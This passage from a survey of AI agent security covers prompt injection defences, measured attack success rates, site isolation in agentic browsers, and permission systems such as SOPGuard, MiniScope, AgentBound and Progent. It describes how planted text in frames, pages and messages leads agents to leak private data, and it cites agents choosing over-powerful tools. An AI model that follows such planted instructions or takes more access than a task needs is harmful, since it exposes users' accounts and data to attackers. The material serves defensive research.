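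This is more precise than an ordinary sandbox. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out that a manipulated agent can still send out confidential data in a plausible message if the sandbox allows email at all. CaMeL can allow the agent to send email but block that message because of what it contains. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* reports that CaMeL eliminated nearly all prompt injection attacks on AgentDojo, a set of simulated agent tasks and attacks, with comparable task performance.

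The main drawback is reduced flexibility, because the planning model has to decide what to do before the content is read. That works for sending a budget, but not for a request such as "do whatever the plumber's email asks", because the necessary steps are in the email. Michael and Roesner note that such systems struggle to remain flexible while running. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) predicts that this drawback will shrink as models get better at planning and writing code. Better planners should be able to plan for more possibilities, but they still cannot plan steps that depend on what an unread email says.

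Someone also has to write the policies. In the example, the interpreter needs an accurate list of the budget's readers, and a wrong list would either block the accountant or admit the outsider. Michael and Roesner surveyed 21 proposed systems that let users influence an agent's permissions. None fully combined little work for the user, formally defined policies and enforcement that gives the same answer every time. CaMeL was not among the 21 because its policies are part of the design and do not vary between users. *Operationalizing CaMeL* warns that features of Python, such as error handling, make it hard to guarantee where information can flow.

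Even correct policies leave room for manipulation. At the W3C discussion, one participant proposed an "outer envelope" of fixed limits, such as which sites an agent may act on for a given request. Another asked what would stop a shop from persuading an agent to choose a slightly more expensive product. The purchase would be within the limits, and since many people use the same agent, one successful sales trick could work on all of them. The first participant agreed but thought this was less serious than a shop being able to read the user's email. That seems right for most purchases. CaMeL has the same weakness because its reading model can still return a misleading summary or a bad recommendation without violating any policy.

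Michael and Roesner also examined five commercial agents from OpenAI and Anthropic in May and June 2026. They found that these products rarely emphasized formal policies or predictable enforcement, and relied mainly on frequent questions to the user or on review by another model. Users' safety therefore depends heavily on how often the models resist an attack.

### Measured success rates since August 2025

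When Anthropic introduced Claude for Chrome, an extension that lets its model act in the browser, it tested the product on 123 prompt injection cases. Attacks succeeded 23.6% of the time when the extension acted without asking the user, and new safeguards reduced this to 11.2%. In *Piloting Claude for Chrome*, Willison (2025) called 11.2% "a catastrophic failure rate" and doubted that anyone could build such an extension safely.

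Later models did better. Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4.5 in the browser against an attacker that adapted its methods and had 100 attempts in each test environment. The attacks succeeded 8.0% of the time against the model alone and 1.4% with improved safeguards. Success rates did not fall steadily from model to model, though. In Anthropic's July 2026 results, professional attackers' prompt injections in the browser succeeded 31.5% of the time against Opus 4.8 without safeguards and 3.70% against its successor, Opus 5. Anthropic had also changed the attacks, so the higher rate does not necessarily mean that Opus 4.8 was weaker than the models of 2025.

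The July 2026 results also cover auto mode, in which detectors called probes scan incoming content for planted instructions, and an automated reviewer can block the agent's actions. With auto mode on, no attack succeeded against Opus 5 in any of the 129 browser scenarios.

Anthropic then commissioned an outside company, Trajectory Labs, to compare its coding agent, Claude Code, with OpenAI's Codex. The test used versions available on 17 July 2026. It had 72 scenarios, which Trajectory Labs kept from Anthropic and ran ten times each, and a successful attack could have led to stolen data or financial fraud outside the test. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives the results:

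| Product and mode | Models | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, auto mode | Fable 5, Opus 5, Sonnet 5 | 0% |
| Claude Code, permission checks bypassed | Anthropic's latest models, on average | 0.09% |
| Codex, Auto-review | GPT-5.6 Sol | 5.83% |
| Codex, Full Access | GPT-5.6 Sol | 19.03% |

OpenAI's automated reviewer cut successful attacks by more than two thirds. Anthropic's reviewer had almost nothing to stop, because the company's models resisted nearly every attack without help. The test is therefore good evidence about the models but provides little about how much auto mode adds.

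The results have other limitations. The attacks had been optimized against Opus 4.7, an older Anthropic model, rather than any of the models tested. Both products used a browser connection built by Trajectory Labs, which lacked the safeguards in the companies' own browser extensions. OpenAI also released a new version of Auto-review shortly before Anthropic published the results.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1, dated 1 September, reports that attacks in 110 browser scenarios succeeded 2.64% of the time without safeguards and never with auto mode. It also gives results from a benchmark of 1,804 attacks that the security company Gray Swan selected from public competitions. An attacker had a 0.1% chance of success against Fable 5.1 in one attempt and 1.0% within 15. Within 15 attempts, the chance was 9.2% against Gemini 3.7 Flash, the most resistant model from another developer,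 and between 24% and 53% against most others.

Anthropic has published much more about prompt injection results than its competitors. In June 2026, VentureBeat found that Anthropic reported results for four kinds of use, while OpenAI gave a single score for known attacks on connected services and Google published none for Gemini 3.x. Users of other agents may have no comparable figure.

### Attackers who adapt

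The success rate of a single attempt is a poor measure of the risk from a persistent attacker. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, a single strong attack in a Gray Swan test succeeded 4.7% of the time, but the rate rose to 33.6% with ten attempts and 63% with 100. If each attempt succeeded independently with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts would be 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With *p* at 4.7%, that is about 38% for ten attempts and 99% for 100. The measured rates are lower, probably because some scenarios were much harder to attack than others.

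The type of task also matters. VentureBeat reported that Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When it operated a computer through the screen, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the success rate reached 78.6% by the 200th attempt.

Anthropic's September system card shows how much attack success rates depend on the attacker. Gray Swan's automated attacker, Shade, learns from earlier attempts. It had 200 attempts at each of 40 coding scenarios, and 2.68% of its attempts against Opus 5 succeeded. Gray Swan then trained a stronger version for longer and on more varied attacks. Against the same model and scenarios, 90.93% of its attempts succeeded. Probes reduced that to 18.21%, although at least one attack still succeeded in every scenario. Anthropic did not include auto mode's review of actions in this test, so the full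 product may do better.

Anthropic considers the test highly permissive because Gray Swan had trained the attacker on the same scenarios used in the evaluation. Real attackers usually do not know exactly how a target's agent is set up, and repeated attempts may give them away. These are reasonable objections to treating 90.93% as an estimate of everyday risk. However, attackers can practice on their own copy of a public product before attacking anyone else's, so keeping an agent's setup secret offers only partial protection.

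The same attacker succeeded in 56.87% of its attempts against Fable 5.1, but all the successful attacks came through an older model, Opus 4.8, which Anthropic's system uses to answer some requests that look like hacking. None succeeded in the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. This may mean that Fable 5.1 is far more resistant, but the two models didn't receive comparable requests, since the system had already diverted the most suspicious ones. Either way, users' protection depends on the whole system, including its weakest model.

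A fixed test can also miss an attack that works very well. Willison wrote of the Trajectory Labs result that he would love to believe Anthropic had solved the problem. On 27 August, Willison (2026) reported in *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* that the security researcher Johann Rehberger had found an attack on auto mode that, by Rehberger's account, works 80% of the time. Both results can be true because Trajectory Labs measured a particular set of attacks, while Rehberger looked for a new one, as anyone attacking a real agent could.

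The test is also too small to rule out a low success rate. If its 720 runs were independent, zero successful attacks would be compatible, at the usual 95% confidence level, with a true success rate of up to about 0.4%. But ten runs of the same scenario are not independent. Counting each of the 72 scenarios once raises the upper bound to about 4%, and that bound applies only to attacks similar to those in the test.

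The falling rates are real progress, especially against attackers who reuse known methods on many people. But they do not provide the assurance that Chrome's ban on inline scripts did, which held however cleverly someone worded a page title. David C advises designers to assume that the worst outcome is the same as giving an attacker direct access to the agent's tools. A 0.1% chance of that may be acceptable for an agent that can only compare flight prices, but not for one that can pay a company's suppliers.

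## Boundaries between websites

A manipulated browser agent can reach every site where the user is logged in, unless something keeps those sites apart. Browsers have used the same-origin policy to keep ordinary web pages apart since 1995. But an agent can carry data from one site to another even while the browser enforces that policy.

### What the same-origin policy covers

A page's origin is the combination of the scheme (which shows, for instance, whether the connection is encrypted), host name and port number in its address. Two pages share an origin only if all three match. A company's main site and billing site therefore have different origins if their host names differ.

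The browser keeps an attacker's page from reading a bank's by labeling the bank's page and data with the bank's origin, and scripts on the attacker's page with the attacker's origin. If one of those scripts requests the user's balance, the browser compares the labels and blocks access. It makes the same comparison if the attacker puts the bank's page in a frame, an area of one page that displays another. Data can pass between the two sites only if the site that holds it explicitly allows it.

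The policy restricts scripts. It doesn't stop a user from copying an account number from the bank's page and pasting it elsewhere, because the user has chosen to do that.

The browser treats an agent's actions as the user's, not as a script's. After the agent reads the bank's page, the text stays in its interaction history. If it later opens the attacker's page and follows planted instructions to type the balance into a form, the browser doesn't block it, because no script has read the bank's page. In some products, the agent can also open the bank's page itself. The browser sends the user's cookies with the request, so the bank responds as it would to the user. Brave, which makes a rival browser, reported in 2025 that a malicious page could lead Perplexity's Comet to access the user's logged-in email, and Willison noted that Perplexity's first fixes later failed.

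A more general account of these routes appears in Trail of Bits' *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities*, which the security company published in January 2026 after testing several products. It divides an agentic browser into four trust zones:

- the chat context, which holds the conversation and the agent's working state
- third-party servers, which usually run the language model
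- browsing origins, meaning the sites the user visits and the private data on them
- the external network, which includes anything an attacker controls

Harm comes from data that crosses between zones without adequate checks. If outside text enters the chat, the agent may repeat falsehoods. If the agent can also send requests to the outside, an attacker can obtain the conversation. If it can also read the user's accounts, it may give away their contents. Trail of Bits achieved each of these outcomes. In another test, data moved from the chat into a site when the agent silently logged the user in to an account the attacker controlled, where the user might then have entered private information. Trail of Bits did not name the products because their makers declined to coordinate disclosure, so outsiders can't tell whether the makers have fixed the flaws.

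### The seven-browser study

Roesner and Kohlbrenner named the products they tested in late January and early February 2026. They built harmless pages about a person called Alice. One page said she liked cats, and a frame inside it, from another site, said she liked horses. A page in a second tab said she liked koalas. They then asked each agent which animals Alice liked. An answer that included horses meant the agent had read the frame. If an agent failed or refused, the researchers repeated the request at least three times in new chats.

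They also checked whether each agent saw pages as the logged-in user did, whether it could read hidden text and passwords, whether it would type into a page, and what it remembered from earlier chats. They tested ChatGPT Atlas both with and without its agent mode. The products differed widely:

| Product | Reads frames from other sites | Reads tabs from other sites | Types into a page when the user asks |
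|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Atlas, agent mode | Yes | No | Yes |
| Chrome with Gemini | Yes | If the user shares them | Yes, in Auto Browse mode |
| Claude for Chrome | Yes | If the user shares them | Yes |
| Perplexity Comet | Yes | No | Yes, except passwords |
| ChatGPT Atlas, ordinary mode | No | Only through chat memory | Only after a switch to agent mode |
| Edge with Copilot | No | Yes | No |
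| Brave Leo | No | If the user shares them | No |
| Firefox AI Mode | No | No | No |

Every agent could see pages with the user's logins, although Atlas's agent mode did so only after the user had chosen a logged-in setting. The products that ignored frames from other sites also ignored frames from the same site, which is stricter than the same-origin policy requires. Firefox was the most cautious, giving its agent only the main text of a page, and only after the user clicked a button to summarize it. At the other extreme, Claude for Chrome and Atlas's agent mode could read passwords that the screen showed as dots.

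The data theft on Atlas took place in agent mode, with a simplified prompt injection. In one version, a page stole data from a frame inside it, and in the other, a frame stole data from the page around it. The second is more worrying because many ordinary pages contain advertisements from outside companies, whereas sensitive sites usually refuse to load in other sites' frames or load there without the user's login.

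Chrome with Gemini, Claude for Chrome and Comet met the preconditions for the same theft, because their agents could read the frame and type into the page. Roesner and Kohlbrenner did not find planted text that worked on these products, but they had not tried to develop a sophisticated attack. They did establish that the separation between sites in all three had come to depend on how well the model resists prompt injection.

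The study also examined whether one site could use an agent to act on another. Claude for Chrome has access to all sites and can run its own JavaScript in any page. It followed instructions from a frame to change the text of the surrounding page, but only after the user confirmed.

A third risk doesn't require prompt injection. Near the end of the tests, Comet listed seven animals that Alice liked, which it had gathered from various pages and earlier conversations. An agent that combines its memories like this could pick up a false phone number from a page impersonating the user's bank, then give it to the user weeks later when they ask how to call the bank.

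Roesner and Kohlbrenner gave the companies more than 60 days' notice. Google, Microsoft and Brave sent thoughtful responses, while Anthropic and Firefox did not reply. OpenAI declined the report because it did not include a full end-to-end prompt injection attack, and Perplexity also declined it, according to the University of Washington. Although OpenAI's reason is understandable for a company that sorts through many bug reports, the study examined what happens after an injection succeeds, and OpenAI has acknowledged that models cannot resist every injection.

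Kohlbrenner told the university that "browser agents aren't ready for the public". In guidance updated in April 2026, Roesner and Kohlbrenner advised particular caution with Claude for Chrome because it can run JavaScript. They considered Brave, Edge and Firefox safer but more limited. That ranking is already out of date, because Brave's Leo could not act on pages when they tested it, but by 5 May 2026 Brave offered an opt-in agent that can do so in all its release channels.

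### SOPBench and SOPGuard

A few months later, *Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers* (June 2026) tested Atlas and Comet again with newer models. It introduced SOPBench, a benchmark that measures how often agents move private data between sites. In each run, the user first asks the agent to do something on a private page, such as a bank account or a pharmacy record. The user then asks for an ordinary task, such as replying to a Reddit post, on a second page where an attacker has planted text. The benchmark has ten kinds of private page and five kinds of second page, most of them synthetic. A run counts as a violation only if the agent writes exactly the data the attacker wanted.

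Across all 50 combinations, Atlas with GPT-5.5 had 99 violations in 150 runs. Comet had 92 with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 100 with Gemini 3.1 Pro, also in 150 runs each. The researchers had to operate these browsers by hand, so they ran each combination only three times and used only attacks they had written themselves.

BrowserOS, an open-source browser, could be tested 100 times for each combination of data source and destination. With GPT-5.4, it leaked data from a company's personnel system to Reddit in 3% of runs, but it leaked most kinds of data to Google Forms every time. The attacker may own the form, and the user expects the agent to fill it in, so a request for one more piece of information looks normal. Leaks of airline data to Reddit rose from 11% to 43% when another model refined the attacker's planted text.

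These rates are far higher than those Anthropic reports for its own browser agent, but the tests are not comparable, partly because SOPBench starts with the private data already in the agent's history.

BrowserOS also leaked data without any attacker. When a page contained a frame from another site and the user asked the agent to summarize the page in a text box, data from the frame ended up in the box in every run. Data never leaked between two separate pages when there was no planted text. A user who requests a summary has arguably agreed to include everything on the page, but most users can't tell which parts of a page come from another site.

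The same paper proposes a fix called SOPGuard, which labels everything the agent reads with the origin of the page. When the agent produces new text, such as a summary or an average, SOPGuard works out which earlier data went into the text and gives it the labels of that data. Before the agent types anything into a page, SOPGuard compares the labels with that page's origin. If they differ, it stops and asks the user. In BrowserOS, SOPGuard reduced violations to zero, made tasks take between 2.07% and 5.79% longer, and had no measurable effect on how many tasks the agent completed.

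Unlike the browser's own rule, SOPGuard depends on a language model. It has the agent's model identify which sources it used for each new text, because labeling the text with every origin in the history, though simple and safe, would cause constant false alarms. GPT-5.4 and OpenAI o3 identified the sources accurately, averaging at least 0.955 out of 1, while the smaller GPT-5.4-mini scored lower. Attackers can try to corrupt this step with planted text, and the strongest such attacks slightly increased the violation rate. The zero violation rate also assumes that users refuse transfers they don't want.

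### Four ways to keep sites apart

Google announced Agent Origin Sets for Chrome in December 2025. Parker (2025), in *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*, describes the design, which works as follows:

1. The model that plans the task proposes the origins it needs.
2. A separate gating function decides which of them are relevant. It does not see any untrusted web content, so a page cannot address it directly.
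3. Chrome puts each approved origin in one of two sets. The agent may only read those in the first, but may also click and type on those in the second.
4. Chrome withholds everything else from the model, including frames from unapproved origins inside approved pages.
5. If the agent tries to move to a new origin, another check decides whether the task justifies it. Chrome also limits addresses the model has written itself to known public ones, because an address can carry private data.

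The first version tracked only the set of origins the agent could both read and act on. This may explain why Roesner and Kohlbrenner found, about two months later, that Gemini still read frames from other sites. They also pointed out that Google had not explained how the gating function determines relevance. As of August 2026, Google was still describing the limit in general terms. *Future Mode Part 2* (Berschadski, 2026) says that Chrome restricts an agent to origins "strictly relevant to the immediate task" but does not mention separate permissions for reading and acting.

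Another approach lets websites help define what agents may do. In *ceLLMate*, Meng, Feng and colleagues (2025) propose that each site publish an agent sitemap, a file that explains what each kind of web request does. It is hard to tell what a click will do, but the request it sends to a shop might clearly mean "place an order". The site, or another trusted party, also writes policies, such as one that allows orders up to a maximum price. When the user gives the agent a task, a language model selects the policies the task needs without seeing any web pages, and the user confirms them. A browser extension then checks every request against those policies.

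Three leading models chose the right policies in more than 94% of tasks in every category tested. They were less reliable at filling in details such as a price limit, and on shopping tasks they got both the policies and the details right 81% to 97% of the time. In a trial on GitLab, scripts that imitated a fully compromised agent attempted 12 attacks, and ceLLMate blocked all of them. This shows that the enforcement works, but all 12 attacks required actions the policies did not allow. Meng and colleagues acknowledge that ceLLMate cannot prevent misuse of a permitted action and does not track where data came from. ceLLMate slowed page loading by 7.25% to 15%.

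A simpler approach is to let the user choose which open tabs to include in a request, as Brave Leo, Chrome with Gemini and Claude for Chrome do. However, a chosen tab can contain frames from other sites, and the agents in Chrome with Gemini and Claude for Chrome read those frames too.

Brave's new agent uses a separate browser profile without the cookies or logins from the user's ordinary browsing. If the agent follows a malicious page's instructions, it can't get into the user's bank account through an existing login. Trail of Bits recommends similar isolation as a short-term measure, but warns that it removes much of the convenience that attracts people to these products. Users can log in again inside the isolated profile, but this takes extra effort and exposes that account to the agent.

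Trail of Bits prefers an extended same-origin policy in the long term. The browser would keep a list of the origins whose content has entered the conversation. The agent could contact any site if the list were empty, but only the listed site if there were one. If there were two or more, the agent could make no requests, because nobody could determine which site had influenced it.

### An invoice and a price page

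Imagine the owner of a small business who receives an invoice on a supplier's billing site, behind a login. The owner asks an agent to compare it with the prices on the supplier's public site, which has a different host name, and to enter any differences in an online spreadsheet run by another company. The task involves three origins, and the repairs treat it very differently:

| Repair | Compare the two pages | Enter the differences in the spreadsheet |
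|---|---|---|
| Extended same-origin policy | Only if the user attaches both pages | No |
| Agent Origin Sets | Yes | Yes, if Chrome lets the agent act on that site |
| ceLLMate | Yes | Yes, if the chosen policies allow editing |
| User-selected tabs | Yes | Yes, in products that can type |
| Separate profile | After a login to the billing site | After a login to the spreadsheet too |
| SOPGuard | Yes | After the user approves |

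The extended policy blocks the most. Once the agent has opened the invoice, it may contact only the billing site, so it cannot fetch the prices. If it opens the price page first, it cannot fetch the invoice. If the owner attaches both pages, the agent can describe the differences in the chat, but the owner has to copy them into the spreadsheet.

The full version of Agent Origin Sets suits this task best. Chrome could let the agent read the billing and price sites but act only on the spreadsheet. Even if someone planted instructions on the price page, the agent could not type the invoice into a form there. The simpler first version would not prevent this, because it let the agent both read and act on every site on the list. User-selected tabs have the same weakness, although they keep the agent out of tabs the owner has not chosen.

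ceLLMate could let the agent view the invoice while forbidding it to pay, which none of the other repairs can express. But planted text could still persuade the agent to copy the whole invoice into the spreadsheet instead of just the differences, and if other people can read the spreadsheet, that is a leak. SOPGuard would ask the owner before such a transfer, but it would also ask before the legitimate one, since both move data from the billing site to the spreadsheet.

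An agent in a separate profile can still use sites that require a login. If the owner logs in to two sites for this task, the agent can access those accounts but not the owner's bank or email. The extra logins would be tedious for someone who does this every day.

### Whether the old rule fits agents at all

Many people want an agent because it can work across sites. Parker gives the example of collecting ingredients on one site and filling a shopping cart on another, and Berschadski imagines agents that retrieve and reconcile invoices from several billing platforms. An agent confined to a single origin could not do either task.

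In *SPIDES*, Zverev, Kim and colleagues (2026) argue that restoring the same-origin policy is neither necessary nor sufficient to protect users. They consider it unnecessary because many legitimate tasks require moving data between sites, including 22 of the 56 harmless tasks in their benchmark. They deliberately included such tasks, so this share is not an estimate of how often people ask agents to do them.

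Their argument that the policy is insufficient is harder to answer. A shop's page may contain the shop's own text, a stranger's review and the user's saved card details, all under one origin. If the review led an agent to post the card details in a public comment on the same site, the agent would not have violated the policy. Trail of Bits demonstrated a similar attack, in which a malicious direct message on Instagram led an agent to reveal names of the user's contacts or excerpts from other messages.

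Zverev and colleagues tested SOPGuard against attacks within and between sites, assuming that the attacker controls whatever the model produces after reading untrusted text. Between 53.2% and 73.2% of the attacks succeeded, depending on the model. No attacks succeeded against SOPGuard on SOPBench, but that benchmark covered only transfers between sites and used real attacks instead of assuming that every attack manipulates the model.

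Their alternative, SPIDES, applies the labels that CaMeL uses to parts of web pages. A site's operator marks which parts it vouches for and who may read each part. SPIDES replaces strangers' text and private data with placeholders before the model sees the page, and checks the labels before the agent clicks, types or moves to another page. It asks the user about any action that would break the rules. In tests, no attack succeeded, and the agent completed between 67.1% and 86.1% of the harmless tasks. These results depend on correct labels, and on users having accounts only with sites whose operators they trust.

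The objection therefore rules out a literal copy of the same-origin policy, but the policy's purpose still makes sense for agents. The policy stops sites from taking each other's data, while leaving people free to move data between sites. An equivalent rule for agents would limit where an agent may send what it has read, with exceptions that follow from the user's request. The full version of Agent Origin Sets does roughly this for whole sites, and SPIDES does it for parts of a page.

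The finer limits need help from websites. Meng and colleagues argue that developers already maintain files similar to agent sitemaps, such as the one listing pages that search engines should avoid, but the researchers had to write their own GitLab sitemap, which covers 51 operations, by hand. They doubt that many sites will soon offer agents purpose-built tools through MCP, because most sites took about two decades to adopt encrypted connections. The same doubt applies to agent sitemaps and to SPIDES's labels. A browser can enforce limits between origins without websites' help because every page's address contains its origin, but it cannot distinguish a stranger's review from a shop's own text unless the shop marks the difference.

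## Permissions declared in advance

Before a Chrome extension runs, its developer has to list the powers it may use, and the browser refuses the extension any protected power not on the list. Several research groups have built similar lists for AI agents, although an agent's needs are harder to predict than an extension's.

### What a manifest permission is

A manifest permission is an entry in an extension's manifest that requests either a protected browser function or access to certain websites. An imaginary extension that saves recipes might have this manifest:

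```json
{
  "manifest_version": 3,
  "name": "Recipe Saver",
  "version": "1.0",
  "permissions": ["storage"],
  "host_permissions": ["https://recipes.example/*"],
  "optional_permissions": ["bookmarks"]
}
```

The storage permission lets the extension keep data in the browser. The host permission on the next line gives it access to every page of one website. The extension cannot read the user's bookmarks at first, but it may ask later. It can never ask for the browsing history, because the developer did not list it.

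Declaring permissions in advance limits the damage if an attacker takes over a legitimate extension, because the attacker gains only the declared powers. It also informs the user, since Chrome shows a warning for some permissions at installation. According to Google's *Permissions list*, for example, an extension that requests permission to modify accessibility features triggers the warning "Change your accessibility settings".

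The browser enforces the declared permissions whether or not the user reads them. After running two user studies, Adrienne Porter Felt (2012) reported that only about 18% of people look at the permissions for a given installation.

### How much permissions reduced the damage

Barth and colleagues found that most of the Firefox extensions they studied had more privileges than they needed, which suggested that a list of permissions could remove a lot of unnecessary power. In a 2012 review, Carlini and colleagues tested whether such a list did this in Chrome.

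They found a flaw in the core, the part that holds the permissions, in 27 of the 100 extensions they reviewed. They rated each of the 27 by the most an attacker could gain. An attacker could reach every website the user visited in 12 extensions, and could get private data such as the browsing history, or access to particular sensitive sites, in eight. Three exposed only minor sites or powers that could annoy the user, and four had no permissions to steal.

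Permissions therefore kept the attacker away from most websites in 15 of the 27 cases. Carlini and colleagues assumed that without a permission system, all 27 flaws would have let the attacker do anything the browser could do. They concluded that permissions are a worthwhile second line of defense but too weak to be the only defense.

They had also expected careless developers to request too many permissions, since someone who ignores basic security advice might not work out which ones are needed. But the vulnerable extensions requested permissions at a slightly lower rate than the other 73, though the difference was not statistically significant. Even developers who failed to write secure code declared permissions well enough to limit the consequences.

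### Requests for every site

The 12 worst cases were extensions with access to all websites, a permission that extensions commonly requested. *The Most Dangerous Code in the Browser*, by Heule, Rifkin and colleagues, examined the manifests of the 500 most popular Chrome extensions in April 2015. More than 71% triggered the warning that the extension could "read and change all your data on the websites you visit". Among the top 50, the share was 88%.

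Some of these extensions certainly needed the access, such as ad blockers, which have to work on every page. Heule and colleagues did not check how many did, but they give two reasons why developers asked for too much. First, Chrome's permissions were coarse, so a developer who needed narrow access often had to request broad access. Second, if an update required a new permission, Chrome disabled the extension until the user approved it, and some users might remove it instead. Developers could avoid that risk by requesting extra permissions at the start.

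Heule and colleagues argue that over-requesting also made the warnings less effective, because users saw the broadest one so often that they became used to accepting it. They proposed letting extensions read sensitive data freely while restricting where they could send it. An extension that counts unread Gmail messages could then contact only Gmail, and would need no permission. SOPGuard applied much the same idea to agentic browsers about a decade later.

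### Optional permissions and Manifest V3

Chrome already had a partial remedy in optional permissions, which an extension requests while it is running. The recipe extension could ask for access to bookmarks when the user first tries to import them, and explain why. Google also notes that Chrome will not disable an extension if an update adds only optional permissions, so developers have less reason to request everything early. Heule and colleagues criticized optional permissions for being as coarse as the others.

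Another remedy, called activeTab, gives an extension temporary access to the current tab when the user clicks on the extension. It triggers no permission warning, according to More Tools' *Chrome Extension Manifest V3 Reference*. With activeTab, the recipe extension could save a recipe from any website without a host permission, but could read only the pages on which the user had clicked it. The click serves as permission, so no separate prompt is needed. activeTab doesn't suit an ad blocker, which has to act before the user clicks anything.

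Under Manifest V2, developers listed website access together with other permissions, as a sample in the older edition of Google's *Declare permissions* shows. Manifest V3 moved website access to its own list, and browser makers later agreed to add a separate list for optional website access. Mozilla's *Add optional_host_permissions in mv3* records that agreement and notes that Safari and Chrome 102 already supported the new list.

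When Firefox adopted Manifest V3, it treated all website access as optional, even if the developer had listed it as required. Users could grant or revoke access in the extension's settings. The forum post *Opt-in permissions for MV3 extensions* describes this change and questions whether it was good for users.

These changes made it easier for users to postpone, refuse or withdraw broad access, but developers can still request access to every website. The sample manifest in the current edition of Google's *Declare permissions* requests this access in its list of optional sites.

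### Whether anyone can list an agent's needs

Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, argue that permissions granted at installation are inadequate for agents. Like Christodorescu and colleagues, they point out that an agent's needs depend on the user's task. The results its tools return may also change what it has to do.

Wu and colleagues give the example of an agent that books a flight. The agent may need the user's name, date of birth and credit card, but a careless or malicious travel tool may also request a passport number, even for a domestic flight. A permission to share personal details with travel tools would cover the unnecessary request as well as the necessary ones. Asking the user about each detail would be more precise, but they think so many questions would defeat the purpose of an automated assistant.

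*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a harder case. A user asks an agent to carry out the tasks in an email, and the email requests a summary of recent messages, posted on the workplace chat service Slack. Nobody can tell that the agent needs Slack until it opens the email, so even a list of permissions drawn up at the start of the task would be incomplete.

The argument is strong for general-purpose assistants and weaker for agents with narrow jobs. An agent that labels incoming bug reports for one project needs to read reports and attach labels, and will probably need to do the same next month. Companies often configure agents by role. In *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents*, Noyan objects that such agents typically hold credentials for every tool the role might ever need. But Noyan's design still sets maximum permissions for each role in advance, then narrows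 them for each task.

Tools are also more predictable than tasks. A server that provides maps has to contact a map service whatever the user is planning, and it has no reason to read the user's files. Its developer can list the permissions it needs, much as an extension developer can. Wu and colleagues similarly concede that permissions granted at installation could manage account logins.

Leaving the choice to the agent is a poor alternative. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites a test of 11 agents in 544 scenarios, in which an agent could choose a tool with more power than the task required. Six of the agents chose such a tool in more than 30% of cases. Microsoft's *Least privilege for AI agents* (2026) warns that organizations are deploying agents faster than they are adapting the systems that control access.

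### OAuth scopes and MiniScope

The most familiar advance permission for agents is the OAuth scope. OAuth is a standard that lets a user give an outside program access to an account without sharing the password. When a user connects an agent to Google Calendar, Google shows its own login page and asks the user to approve access. Google then issues a temporary token with one or more scopes, each of which allows certain operations, such as reading events.

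Scopes have the same weakness as Chrome's permissions if a developer requests too many. Zhu, Tseng and colleagues (2025), in *MiniScope*, found six real connectors, the components that link agents to outside services, with more access than they needed. Their system, MiniScope, starts an agent with no permissions and works out the smallest sufficient set for each request:

1. The agent submits a plan that lists the operations it wants to perform.
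2. A solver, which is ordinary software, finds the cheapest combination of scopes that allows all of them. The cost of a scope depends on how many operations it allows.
3. If the user has not already granted those scopes, MiniScope asks for them. The user can allow them once, for the session or always.
4. MiniScope checks every call against the granted scopes. It also keeps the user's real credentials away from the agent, which therefore cannot bypass the check.

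The solver minimizes Σ *c*ₛ*x*ₛ, where *x*ₛ is 1 if it selects scope *s* and 0 otherwise, and *c*ₛ is the weight assigned to that scope. Every planned operation must fall under at least one selected scope. Because scopes overlap, choosing the narrowest scope for each operation separately would not always give the lowest total. In Google Calendar, 24 of the 37 operations fall under more than one scope.

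Zhu and colleagues tested MiniScope on artificial requests for ten real applications, including Gmail, Slack and Zoom, and found that it made the agent at most about 7% slower. When they had language models choose the permissions instead, proprietary models found the smallest set in 70% to 83% of cases and open models in 20% to 34%. In a simulation of three months of Gmail use, MiniScope asked for confirmation between 18% of the time and 60%, a high rate for an assistant that people use every day, depending on the type of user.

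Which permissions are "smallest" also depends on what the solver counts. Google Calendar has one scope for reading events and another for reading only public events. MiniScope treats the second as broader because it allows more operations, although most users would rather expose only their public events. Counting operations also gives deletion the same weight as reading. Developers can substitute another measure, but someone has to decide how much worse one permission is than another.

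*Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) points out that Zhu and colleagues do not discuss whether the best set is unique. Two sets of scopes can each suffice for a task without either containing the other. One might let the agent read more, while the other lets it change a few things. Least privilege alone does not determine which is better.

### AgentBound's manifests for tool servers

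OAuth scopes protect online accounts, but many MCP servers run on the user's own computer. These servers are native programs with the user's full privileges, much as browser plugins were. MCP's own declarations establish which features the agent and the server support, but *Agent libOS* (2026) notes that the protocol does not sandbox the server's code.

*AgentBound* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2025), which is modeled on Android's permissions, adds a manifest and a sandbox. The manifest lists general powers, such as reading files or making network connections. When the agent starts the server, the user approves specific versions of these powers, such as access to one folder and one web address. AgentBound then runs the server in a container, an isolated environment that blocks everything the user hasn't approved. The developer doesn't have to change the server's code.

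Thousands of existing servers have no such manifest, so Bühler and colleagues had language models generate manifests for 296 popular servers from their source code. About 83% of these servers needed to make network connections and 74% needed to read files, but only 49% needed to write files. Few needed permissions such as screen capture.

They sent 96 of the manifests to the servers' developers, and report that 80.9% were accurate. But almost three quarters of the developers did not respond, and the percentages imply that only 17 accepted the manifest and four rejected it. One developer complained that the manifest requested access to files the server never used. In a more detailed check, the generated manifests for 48 servers were compared with manifests that two of the researchers had written by hand. They agreed on 787 of 816 entries, or 96.4%. In 23 of the 29 disagreements, the model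 had left out a permission that the researcher had included. Such a mistake may stop the server from working properly, but it does not give an attacker more access.

The sandbox blocked attacks that needed access the manifest didn't list. Bühler and colleagues wrote a server that tried to steal a login key from the computer, and it succeeded without AgentBound. With network access blocked, the server could read the key but not send it, and in the full sandbox it could not read the key. AgentBound also stopped a maps server that secretly tried to contact an attacker's address. The sandbox added up to about 400 milliseconds to a server's startup and less than a millisecond to each operation after that.

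### Progent's rules for tools and arguments

A manifest that allows a server to send email does not restrict who receives it. Progent's rules can restrict recipients because they also cover a tool's arguments, which are the details the agent supplies when it calls the tool. A rule might allow the agent to read only the 20 most recent emails, or to send Slack messages only to the user. Progent blocks any call that no rule allows.

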